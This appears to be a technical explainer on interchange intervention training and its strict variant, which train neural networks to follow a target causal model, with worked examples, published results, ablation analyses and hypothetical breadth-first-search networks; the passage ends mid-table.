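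| Swapped | Base input | Source input | $h_1 + h_2$ | Score before | Score after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ | false, true | true, false | 0.45 + 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| $V_1$ | false, true | true, true | 0.50 + 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| $V_1$ | true, true | true, false | 0.45 + 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| $V_2$ | true, false | false, true | 0.45 + 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| $V_2$ | true, false | true, true | 0.45 + 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
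| $V_2$ | true, true | false, true | 0.50 + 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |

Four of the failures are exact ties, which count as false because the score has to exceed zero. If ties counted as true, only two swaps would fail and the accuracy would be 93.75%.

The third and sixth rows show the same kind of failure. In the third, $V_1$ is true on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing in the algorithm. In the network, the swap replaces 0.50 with 0.45, which flips the answer. The network therefore has two activations for the same value of $V_1$ that are not interchangeable.

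Geiger and colleagues give the network's weights after training once on the swap in the first row. These weights match a single gradient step on the logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.1. At a score of $-0.05$, the network gives "true" a probability of 0.4875. The error is $1 - 0.4875 = 0.5125$, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives a step of about 0.0512. Each weight changes by that step times the activation it multiplies.

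- The source input is (true, false), so $W_1$ becomes $[0.5012, 0.05]$.
- The base input is (false, true), so $W_2$ becomes $[0.05, 0.5512]$.
- The bias rises to $-0.9488$, and the output weights rise to 1.0231 and 1.0256.

Here the change in $W_1$ comes entirely from the source run, and the change in $W_2$ comes entirely from the base run. The two runs share no weights below the swap, so this network is too small to show a double update.

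After this step, all six scores are positive and the other 26 swaps still succeed, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The four ordinary answers have not changed. Each hidden unit still receives 0.05 of the other unit's input, but the step made the main weights larger and the threshold lower, so a true answer no longer depends on these leaks.

### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to $V$. The loss is a sum of non-negative terms, so if it is zero, every term is zero. They assume that a term can be zero only if the network's answer equals the label. The outputs of the network and the algorithm therefore match for every pair of base and source inputs, which is the definition of causal abstraction given earlier.

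Perfect interchange intervention accuracy does not require zero loss. After its update, the network for "and" has perfect accuracy and a loss well above zero. If zero loss were required, perfect accuracy would be unattainable, because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the network gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1, and finite scores never produce that probability.

A weaker condition is enough for cross-entropy. The loss on one pair is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the algorithm's answer. If that loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, $p$ is above one half and the highest-scoring answer is the right one. A total loss below 0.69 over all pairs would therefore establish the abstraction. For the swap in the first row, the update reduced the loss from 0.72 to 0.63.

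The "all pairs" condition is hard to satisfy in practice. The language experiment described below had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs. Geiger and colleagues trained on one million of these, or 0.0004%. A low loss on such a sample is good evidence about similar pairs, but it is no longer a proof, and it is not evidence about kinds of input missing from the sample.

### Why single swaps do not cover joint ones

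Like the definition of causal abstraction behind it, the guarantee covers one intermediate variable at a time, with the others marginalised out (replaced by the rules that compute them). For $V_1$, the algorithm for "and" reduces to "$V_1$ and the second input". For $V_2$, it reduces to "the first input and $V_2$", which has its own guarantee. Even together, the two guarantees don't cover runs in which interventions set both $V_1$ and $V_2$.

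This makes no difference in the small network, because its score depends only on $h_1$ and $h_2$, and swapping $h_1$ already produces every combination of an $h_1$ from one input with an $h_2$ from another. But suppose we add recall, so that the output stage also receives the original inputs. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be copies of the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. The output stage returns "$h_1$ and $h_2$" unless $h_1$ differs from $x_1$ and $h_2$ differs from $x_2$, in which case it returns "$x_1$ and $x_2$".

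This network passes all 32 single swaps because a single swap can make at most one copy disagree, and its IIT loss can be arbitrarily close to zero. But if we swap both variables, with (false, false) as the base input and (true, true) as the source input, the algorithm returns true and the network returns false. The example is contrived, but single-swap training would not discourage such a network.

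Causal abstraction theory has stricter relations that exclude it. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) calls an abstraction strong only if it covers every intervention on the high-level model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines interchange queries for every collection of non-overlapping sets of variables, with a separate source input for each set.

The same training method works for joint swaps, and *pyvene* supports taking values from several sources at once. With $k$ variables and $N$ inputs, there are $kN^2$ single swaps, but there are $N^{k+1}$ combinations if each variable can take its value from a different source. That is far too many to enumerate for an algorithm with a bit for every node at every step. Both single and joint swaps also leave the unaligned components untouched.

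### Comparison with multi-task training: MNIST-PVR

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three tasks and compared it on each with multi-task training, which uses small classifiers to predict $V$ from $\Pi(V)$. Multi-task training is the method most similar to step supervision, because it uses the same variables in the same places as IIT but without swaps. None of the three target causal models contains a loop, so the tasks are simpler in structure than most of the CLRS algorithms.

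In MNIST-PVR (pointer-value retrieval), the input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The target causal model has one variable for each digit and looks up the answer from them. The network is ResNet18, a standard image network. Geiger and colleagues divided one of its early layers into quadrants and paired each quadrant with the digit in the same position in the grid.

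The test set is deliberately unlike the training set. Training images never have 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. To do well on the test images, the network has to recognise digits in positions where they never appeared during training.

For this task, Geiger and colleagues also used typed swaps. All four variables hold a digit, so a value can move from one variable to another. Suppose the source image has a 2 in the bottom left and the pointer in the base image selects the top right. A typed swap copies the activations for that 2 into the top-right quadrant, and the label is 2. This trains the network on a 2 in the top right even though no training image has one there. As a further comparison, they used data augmentation, which pastes a random quadrant of one image into a random quadrant of another and labels the result with the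 causal model.

| Training | Answers, training set | Answers, test set | Interchange accuracy, training set | Interchange accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| IIT without typed swaps | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Image augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
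| IIT and multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

On the test set, IIT gets 93.93% of answers right and multi-task training gets none, but this comparison overstates the effect of swapping alone. Without typed swaps, IIT gets only 0.09%. Typed swaps build in the assumption that a digit means the same thing in every position, which the multi-task classifiers, one for each quadrant, lacked. Image augmentation makes the same assumption without changing the hidden state, and it reaches 90.90%. So most of the gain on the test set seems to come from new combinations of digits and positions. Geiger and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this task, so IIT's three-point lead over augmentation is hard to judge.

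The training set allows a fairer comparison of IIT and multi-task training, because there neither method needs information about missing combinations. Without typed swaps, IIT raises interchange accuracy from 88.80% to 99.47%, whereas multi-task training raises it only to 89.35%. Supervising the variables directly did almost nothing to make the network's output depend on them in the right way. (Ordinary training does well here because image networks of this kind keep information near its original position.)

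The network that scored 99.47% on the training set has the lowest interchange accuracy of all the networks on the test set, 16.88%.

### Navigation commands

The second task, ReaSCAN, is to follow commands in a grid world, such as walking to an object. The target causal model extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object in the grid, calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and produces the sequence of actions. The network combines an image encoder with recurrent networks (LSTMs) that read the command and write the actions. Geiger and colleagues took the 75 numbers in the command-reading LSTM's state at the noun and assigned 25 each to size, colour and shape. They divided the 100 numbers in the action-writing LSTM's initial state between the two distances.

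They made four test sets, each leaving something out of training:

- Novel colour: the network has to find yellow squares, after training on yellow circles and red squares.
- Novel size: it has to find small cylinders, after training on big cylinders and small squares.
- Novel direction: the target lies to the south-west, where no training target was.
- Novel length: the command takes 11 to 13 actions, where training stopped at 10.

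The scores are percentages of action sequences that match exactly, averaged over three runs.

| | Novel colour | Novel size | Novel direction | Novel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary runs** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| IIT | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |
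| **After a swap** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 44.26 | 35.57 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Multi-task | 68.42 | 45.83 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| IIT | 70.63 | 65.18 | 5.24 | 4.75 |
| IIT and multi-task | 70.73 | 75.34 | 11.79 | 8.49 |

Multi-task training matches IIT on novel colours. Each method leads on one measure by two or three points, which is less than the spread between runs. Multi-task training also raised interchange accuracy there by 24 points, so supervising a variable can sometimes lead a network to use it, even without swaps in training. On novel sizes, IIT leads by about 26 points on ordinary runs and 19 points after swaps.

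The two methods work best together, particularly on the harder test sets. This may be because the classifiers give the lower layers a direct signal about what to store, while the swaps train the rest of the network to use that information. But even the combined method gets fewer than 12% of swaps right on novel directions and fewer than 9% on novel lengths, so these networks can't be said to implement the target causal model on such inputs.

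Geiger and colleagues also found that the results depended substantially on which hidden states they aligned with which variables, and on how they chose the input pairs. On MNIST-PVR, aligning a layer near the end of the network did not work. IIT can therefore fail because of poor alignment, even when the network is large enough and the causal model is right.

### Right answers without the intended structure: MQNLI

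The third task, MQNLI, is to decide how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The target causal model has a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. In the example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The causal model combines that relation with the rest of the sentences to get the answer.

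The network is BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers. Earlier work had found that BERT reached about 90% accuracy on this task after ordinary fine-tuning but represented the relation only partially. Geiger and colleagues paired the variable with the hidden state at the verb of the first sentence and tried several layers. For each base input they drew 20 source inputs to swap in, and tried to have ten of the swaps change the correct answer. If few swaps had changed it, the network could have kept the loss low on most of them by ignoring the swaps.

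When the variable was placed at layer 6 or above, IIT brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. When it was placed in the first few layers, even ordinary accuracy was lower. This may be because the relation depends on words from both sentences, and the model has had few layers in which to combine them at the verb.

Data augmentation, which replaced verb phrases in the input sentences, also produced networks with perfect answers, but their interchange accuracy was very low. On MNIST-PVR, augmentation had given an interchange accuracy of 92.00%. Augmentation can therefore produce the target structure in one network and not in another, and which has happened cannot be determined from the answers alone.

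A low score shows only that the variable is not where the alignment puts it. The augmented network might still have the variable, storing the relation at another word or spreading it over several. With IIT, the researcher chooses in advance where the variable should be and trains the network to put it there, so a high score supports a specific claim without a search for the right alignment.

### Later uses of IIT

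The algorithm in IIT can itself be a neural network. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) trained small language models to imitate a larger one, BERT. They paired layers of the two models and trained the small model to match the large model's output after the same swap in both. Adding this to ordinary distillation lowered a six-layer model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 15.69 to 13.45 and raised its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 75.80 to 77.14. Neither result measures how closely the small model follows the large one under intervention.

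Typed swaps proved useful for spelling. Most language models process text in chunks of several letters and have no direct access to the individual letters. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reserved 16 numbers of a hidden state for each letter in a chunk. In one task, the model reverses a string. If the base input is "abc" and the source input is "def", swapping the source's first letter into the base's third position should change the output from "cba" to "dba".

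Because training fixes where each letter is stored in the hidden state, Huang and colleagues could assemble the hidden state for an unfamiliar chunk from average letter representations. On unscrambling words with unfamiliar chunks, accuracy rose from 2.91% to 72.63%. On reversing strings, it rose from 0.25% to 28.01%, still far below the 99.09% of a model that reads single letters. On correcting misspelt single words, it hardly changed, from 63.21% to 63.91%. The large gains depend partly on assembling the hidden states at test time, which can't be done with an ordinary network because it has no known place for each letter.

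In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) predicted blood glucose after breakfast in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model was an established simulator with 13 state variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the blood. They collapsed its time steps into one and deleted some terms to remove feedback loops. The network had one module for each variable, connected in the same pattern as the simulator's variables. They trained it on 160 simulated patients and tested it on 30 others, with ten training runs per method.

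| Minutes after the meal | Mean squared error, ordinary training | Mean squared error, IIT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 301.47 | 255.60 |
| 45 | 560.33 | 538.63 |
| 60 | 981.09 | 885.20 |
| 120 | 704.50 | 642.95 |

The average error was 4% to 15% lower with IIT at all four times. But the runs varied widely, and Esponera and Cinà did no statistical test because the sample was small. When they used the simulator with its feedback loops intact, IIT did not help consistently across the four network designs they tried.

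The interchange loss fell during training but did not reach zero, and errors were slightly larger for glucose in the blood plasma and tissues. Esponera and Cinà report these losses only for the networks trained with IIT, so some of the agreement may come from wiring the modules like the simulator rather than from IIT. They also point out that IIT trains a network to match the causal model even where that model is wrong. Their own simplification is an example, since deleting the feedback terms visibly changed the glucose values the network had to predict.

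Other work uses the loss for different purposes. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to train a model that explains classifiers' decisions in words. It describes IIT as ensuring that one model mirrors another's decision-making, but the theorem supports this claim only when the loss is zero. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) freezes the language model and trains only a map from its hidden states to features. Such training can find a variable the model already uses, but it cannot make the model use a new one.

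*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains language models to report one of their own internal values. With ordinary fine-tuning, a model can learn to base its report on other features that correlate with that value. To counter this, the paper overwrites the value with a random one during the run and trains the model to report the replacement. IIT takes the replacement from another input instead, but both methods are meant to make the output depend on the chosen internal state.

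## Strict interchange intervention training

IIT swaps values only into the parts of the network that the alignment pairs with a variable. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that the other parts can still affect the output, even when the aligned parts behave exactly as the algorithm predicts. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), their remedy, also swaps values into the unaligned parts and penalises the network if its output changes.

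### How unaligned components escape IIT

Gupta and colleagues use the target $3x+2$ and a three-unit network, in which only one unit belongs to the circuit, to explain the problem. The weights here are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The aligned unit computes $a = 3x$, the two unaligned units compute $u_1 = x$ and $u_2 = -x$, and the output is $a + u_1 + u_2 + 2$.

The unaligned units cancel on every ordinary input, so the network answers them all correctly. Swaps on the aligned unit also succeed. With 1 as the base input and 4 as the source input, $a$ becomes 12, the other two units stay at 1 and −1, and the output is 14, which is the algorithm's answer. But if we swap $u_1$ instead, the output goes from 5 to $3 + 4 - 1 + 2 = 8$. In general, the output changes by $s - b$, the source input minus the base input. The algorithm has no variable that corresponds to $u_1$,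 so the swap should not have changed the output.

Swapping both unaligned units together would not change the output, because 4 and −4 also cancel. IIT already ensures this, because it trains on base input 4 with the aligned unit taken from input 1, which gives the same three activations as base input 1 with both unaligned units taken from input 4. So in this network IIT constrains the unaligned units as a pair but not individually.

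In a network with more layers, an unaligned component can also be downstream of an aligned one. Suppose a later, unaligned unit copies $a$ and the output depends only on the copy. Swapping $a$ also changes the copy, so the network satisfies IIT, but swapping the copy alone completely determines the output.

None of this contradicts the proof that zero IIT loss gives causal abstraction, since that proof covers only swaps on aligned parts. But Geiger and colleagues also call the relation a "constructive abstraction", a term they take from Beckers and Halpern. Gupta objects, on his web page about the project *InterpBench* (2024), that Beckers and Halpern's definition also covers interventions on the unaligned parts. He gives a formal counterexample, which he says the language model Claude wrote for him. The network for $3x+2$ supports his objection, because its IIT loss is zero but setting $u_1$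 by hand to anything other than $x$ makes the output wrong.

### The strictness loss

SIIT adds a loss for swaps on an unaligned component $U$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}_\theta, b, s, U)\Big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. It serves as the label because the swap corresponds to no change in the algorithm.

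The full objective has three parts. The third is a behaviour loss, the usual error on runs without any swap:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{IIT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} + w_{\text{strict}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} + w_{\text{beh}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{beh}}$$

To see what each part contributes, suppose the three units for $3x+2$ compute $\alpha x$, $px$ and $qx$, where the first is the aligned unit, and the output is their sum plus 2. Each loss is zero on all inputs only for certain values of $\alpha$, $p$ and $q$.

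| Loss | Condition for zero loss |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | $\alpha + p + q = 3$ |
| IIT, swapping the aligned unit | $\alpha = 3$ and $p + q = 0$ |
| Strictness, swapping each unaligned unit | $\alpha = 3$ and $p = q = 0$ |

The network with $p = 1$ and $q = -1$ meets the first two conditions but fails the third. In this example, the strictness loss is enough by itself because there is only one aligned unit. With several aligned variables, the strictness loss would not determine which part of the network holds which variable, so training still needs the IIT loss.

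Algorithm 1, in the appendix of *InterpBench*, gives the procedure. For each pair of base and source inputs, training goes through three steps.

1. Make one IIT update for a randomly chosen variable of the algorithm.
2. Pick one unaligned component at random, swap it using the same two inputs, and update the weights to bring the output closer to the correct answer for the base input.
3. Run the base input without a swap, and update the weights on the ordinary error.

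Gupta also tried blocking the gradients outside the circuit and freezing the weights there, but neither worked as well as the strictness loss. He suspects this was because the networks were small and started from random weights, so unaligned components kept adding noise to the signals the circuit needed. The strictness loss greatly reduced the size of some of those components' activations.

### Why one swap at a time can miss redundant copies

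Algorithm 1 never swaps two unaligned components together, so it can miss copies that change the output only when swapped together. Suppose the aligned unit again computes $a = 3x$, and two unaligned units in the next layer each copy $a$. The output layer takes the median of all three and adds 2. The table shows what happens with base input 1 and source input 4.

| Swapped | $a$ | First copy | Second copy | Output | Correct output |
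|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| $a$ | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| First copy | 3 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both copies | 3 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 5 |

All three parts of the objective are zero for this network. A single wrong copy does not change the median, so the strictness loss is zero, but the two copies together can override the aligned unit.

Ordinary training can produce backups of this general kind. In the language model GPT-2 small, three attention heads (components that move information between words) help supply "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum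 of the separate effects. They also prove that measuring parts one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

Gupta and colleagues later changed the strictness loss to discourage backups. The new version selects each unaligned component with probability one half and swaps all the selected ones at once. In the median network, it would swap both copies in a quarter of the updates and so detect them. It would also detect the cancelling pair $x$ and $-x$, because half of the updates would swap only one of them. Gupta and colleagues also add the three losses together and make one update instead of three, which they say makes training more stable.

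They used this version for 69 further models, but the 16 models they examined in detail come from Algorithm 1, which uses single swaps. Random selection also has limits, since $n$ unaligned components have $2^n$ possible subsets. Gupta gives the exponential growth in the number of interventions as one reason he thinks the method doesn't scale.

### The test on 16 compiled programs

Gupta and colleagues built their target causal models with Tracr, which compiles a program into a working transformer. GPT-4 wrote the 16 programs, whose tasks include removing consecutive duplicates from a sequence, flagging spam by its keywords, and computing the fraction of "x" tokens so far. The variables of each target model are the compiled transformer's attention heads and MLPs (small networks that process each position separately).

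The new transformers had up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually had one or two, which left spare heads for the strictness loss to act on. Each compiled head was paired with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP with the MLP in that layer.

The IIT and behaviour losses each had a weight of 1. The strictness weight was 0.4 for nine of the tasks, 0.5 for one, 1 for five and 10 for the task about the fraction of "x". Depending on the task, training used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs in batches of 512, with a validation set a fifth as large. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

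In short runs on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 gave the best results on average. Lower values reduced strict accuracy (the share of swaps on unaligned components that leave the output unchanged), and higher values reduced interchange intervention accuracy. The effects of the weight and the random seed varied a lot between tasks. Gupta and colleagues trained all 16 models until they reached 100% on both accuracy measures on the validation set. This is not always possible. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add models for 30 more programs, 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

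For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained IIT models in the same way but with the strictness weight at zero. These also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. To find out which components mattered, they measured the effect of each component $V$, averaging the following quantity over pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{effect}_V(b,s) = \mathbb{1}\big\{\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, V) \neq y_b\big\}$$

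This is the share of swaps that make the output wrong. For the two tasks with numerical answers, an output counted as wrong if it was off by at least 0.05.

In their plots for seven randomly chosen tasks, unaligned components have consistently high effects in the IIT models and low effects in the SIIT models and the compiled transformers. Across all 16 tasks, several unaligned components had much larger effects under IIT than under SIIT. The IIT models, like the $3x+2$ example, therefore used components outside the intended circuit despite perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

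In 12 of the 16 SIIT models, the effect of every unaligned component rounded to 0%. The largest effects were 9%, in the model for the fraction of "x", and 4%, in a model that extracts the unique tokens of a sequence. These effects are surprising because both models had perfect strict accuracy, but the validation runs may not have included the rare combinations of component and inputs that fail.

Aligned components usually had large effects. In 11 models, every swap on every aligned component made the output wrong. But in the model that only copies its input, at least one aligned component had no measurable effect, so even a known circuit can contain parts that show no effect when swapped one at a time.

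### Mean ablation and zero ablation

The SIIT models were trained on swaps, so Gupta and colleagues also tested them with two interventions not used in training. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over the dataset, and zero ablation replaces it with zeros. The table shows the largest effect of any unaligned component in each model, in per cent.

| Task | Swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
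|---|---|---|---|
| Open minus closed brackets, as fractions | 0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Fraction of "x" so far | 9 | 9 | 42.8 |
| Count words by length | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 1 | 1 | 11.2 |
| Extract unique tokens | 4 | 4 | 10.7 |
| Detect spam | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Repeat tokens in a cascade | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| The other eight tasks | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

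Like the swaps, mean ablation shows that almost only the circuit affects the output. Under zero ablation, unaligned components also matter in half of the models. The two worst cases are the tasks with numerical answers, where a small shift is enough to count as an error. In the bracket model, zeroing the median unaligned component made 75% of the outputs wrong. In the spam model, zeroing an aligned component had no effect, while zeroing an unaligned one changed up to a tenth of the answers, which is the reverse of the expected pattern.

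Gupta and colleagues write that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but they also note that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable.

On the first reading, the unaligned components contribute a constant to the output. Suppose the network for $3x+2$ has an unaligned unit that is always 5, and its bias is −3 instead of 2. The output is $3x + 5 - 3$, which is correct. A swap replaces 5 with 5, so the strictness loss is zero, and mean ablation also leaves the 5 in place. Zero ablation removes it, and the output becomes $3x - 3$. The unit carries no information about the input, but the aligned unit and the bias give the wrong answer without it.

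The second reading is that the test itself causes the errors. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) calls zero an arbitrary value and notes that later components may rely on a component's average activation as an implicit bias. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant component could push later components into states outside their normal range. Any resulting errors would then come from the unusual value, not from the loss of anything the network normally uses.

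These readings overlap, because an average that serves as an implicit bias is a constant contribution. If we write a component's activation as $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average and $\delta(x)$ varies with the input, mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, while zero ablation removes both. The two ablations should therefore differ most when $\mu$ is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern in language models. The performance drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or above in most models, whose average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not.

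Gupta and colleagues report that in the SIIT models, most unaligned components with a large effect under zero ablation had small activations that varied little, which fits the first reading. They single out one exception, the last MLP in the word-length model, whose role they do not understand.

A constant output from an unaligned component is compatible with the claim that the network's output responds correctly to the algorithm's variables, and one could move the constant into a bias without changing any answer. But it counts against the claim that the circuit can carry out the algorithm alone. It also counts against constructive abstraction as Gupta interprets it, because that definition allows any setting of the unaligned parts, including zero. The strictness loss tests only values that the components take on real inputs, so it closes only part of the gap Gupta identified. A component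 that is constant on the training inputs may also vary on other kinds of input.

### Removing everything outside the circuit

When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all the unaligned components together, only two of the 16 models kept all their answers. Mean ablation preserves each component's average, so the loss of a constant contribution cannot explain the changed answers. The 14 models with categorical answers averaged 86% accuracy under mean ablation and 80% under zero ablation. The model that copies its input fell to 63% under both, although none of its unaligned components had an effect above 1% when ablated alone.

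The model for the fraction of "x" scored 0% under joint mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues point out that this score depends on the tolerance for error, and rises to 84.1% with a tolerance of 0.25 and 98.9% with a tolerance of 0.5. But an error of 0.25 is large, because the correct answers lie between 0 and 1.

They attribute such drops to ablating many components at once, which can push activations outside their normal range. Redundant copies would also produce this pattern, and Algorithm 1 doesn't prevent such copies. Jointly swapping in all the unaligned values from one source input would be a better test for copies, because those values would at least have occurred together in a real run.

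## Breadth-first search under each training objective

The training methods described so far are easier to compare on a problem small enough to check by hand. In this example, four nodes are connected in a row, 1–2–3–4, and breadth-first search spreads twice from a start node. The networks are hypothetical, and the counts come from working through every case, not from an experiment.

Let $r_i$ be node $i$'s bit after the first spread and $y_i$ its bit after the second, which is the answer. (In the causal model given earlier, $x_i^{(1)}$ marks only the start node, so these are $x_i^{(2)}$ and $x_i^{(3)}$.)

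| Start node | Bits after the first spread | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

Suppose a network, called the distance network, gets these bits right without running the search. The alignment pairs $r_i$ with a slot in each node's hidden state. In an unaligned part of the hidden state, the network computes each node's distance from the start node. It writes 1 in the slot if the distance is at most 1, and outputs 1 if the distance is at most 2. No later computation uses the slots.

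In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) present a toolbox that searches graph neural networks for circuits, the small sets of neurons and connections that perform a task. They trained a network on breadth-first search and the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm together, then used the toolbox to find that the network had learned a shortcut for breadth-first search based on the shortest-path distances.

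### Three objectives that miss the shortcut

The distance network gives the right answer from all four start nodes, so training on outputs has nothing to correct. It also writes the right bits after the first spread, so it satisfies step supervision.

For breadth-first search, the invariance test in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* adds a disconnected subgraph whose nodes have higher numbers than the original ones. No path leads from the start node into the new part, so the distances between the original nodes stay the same, and so do all the bits that the distance network computes from them. (The CLRS version of the task uses predecessors instead of reached bits. The distance network could supply those too, because a node's predecessor is a neighbour one edge closer to the start node.)

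Under an interchange intervention, the algorithm and the distance network give different answers. Suppose the base run starts at node 1 and the source run at node 4. Copying node 4's slot from the source run into the base run changes the bits after the first spread from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 1). In the algorithm, node 4 stays reached and node 3 has two reached neighbours, so the answer is (1, 1, 1, 1). The distance network still answers (1, 1, 1, 0), because node 4 is three edges from node 1 whatever its slot contains.

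### Counting all 64 swaps

Four base runs, four source runs and four nodes give 64 ways to swap one node's bit. In 36 of them, the copied bit equals the one it replaces. Half of the other 28 switch a bit on and half switch one off, but only 14 of the 28 change the algorithm's answer. The table lists the seven of these 14 whose base run starts at node 1 or 2. The other seven are their mirror images.

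| Base start | Node swapped | Source start | Bits after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Distance network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 or 4 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The distance network fails all 14 and passes the other 50, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 78.1% even though it never uses the bits. The score rises to 94.5% (242 of 256 node answers) if we count each node separately, as most CLRS scores do, because each failure gets only one of the four nodes wrong.

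A second network, the "or" network, marks a node as reached if either the algorithm's rule or the distance shortcut does. When a swap switches a bit on, the rule gives the correct answer and the shortcut adds no nodes. When a swap switches a bit off, the shortcut can put back nodes that the algorithm would leave out. Ten of the 14 swaps that switch a bit off make no difference, because neighbours restore everything that was lost. The network fails the other four (the first and last rows of the table and their mirror images), so it scores 93.75%.

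As with the "and" network, swaps that leave the algorithm's answer unchanged inflate both scores. On the 14 swaps that change it, the distance network gets none right and the "or" network gets ten right (71.4%). A researcher testing a trained network should report accuracy on these swaps alongside the overall accuracy.

Single-node swaps can also miss a fault. A network might apply the algorithm's rule but always turn the start node back on, because the input still marks it. On ordinary runs, the start node and all its neighbours are reached after the first spread. Swapping one bit can erase only one of them, so the rule restores the start node anyway, and this "restart" network passes all 64 swaps. It fails if we copy all four bits from a run that starts at node 4 into a run that starts at node 1. The algorithm then outputs (0, 1, 1, 1), but the restart network outputs (1, 1, 1, 1).

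There are only 16 of these whole-state swaps, but they are much more demanding:

| Network | One node at a time (64 swaps) | All four nodes together (16 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 78.1% | 37.5% |
| "Or" | 93.8% | 62.5% |
| Restart | 100% | 87.5% |

### Which wrong solutions each objective excludes

The last two networks in the comparison are also wrong. By the end of the first spread, the early network has marked every node within two edges of the start node, and it then copies those bits to the output. It gives the right answers, but its bits after the first spread are one step ahead of the algorithm's.

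The position network uses the number that identifies each node. Veličković and colleagues space these numbers evenly between 0 and 1. If the four nodes are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a network can get the right bits by marking nodes within 0.4 of the start node after the first spread and within 0.7 after the second. If we add four nodes, neighbours are only 1/7 apart, so the network marks node 3 too early, after the first spread from node 1.

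In the table below, "excluded" means that the network cannot satisfy the objective on all the inputs or swaps in question.

| Objective | Early | Position | Distance | "Or" | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
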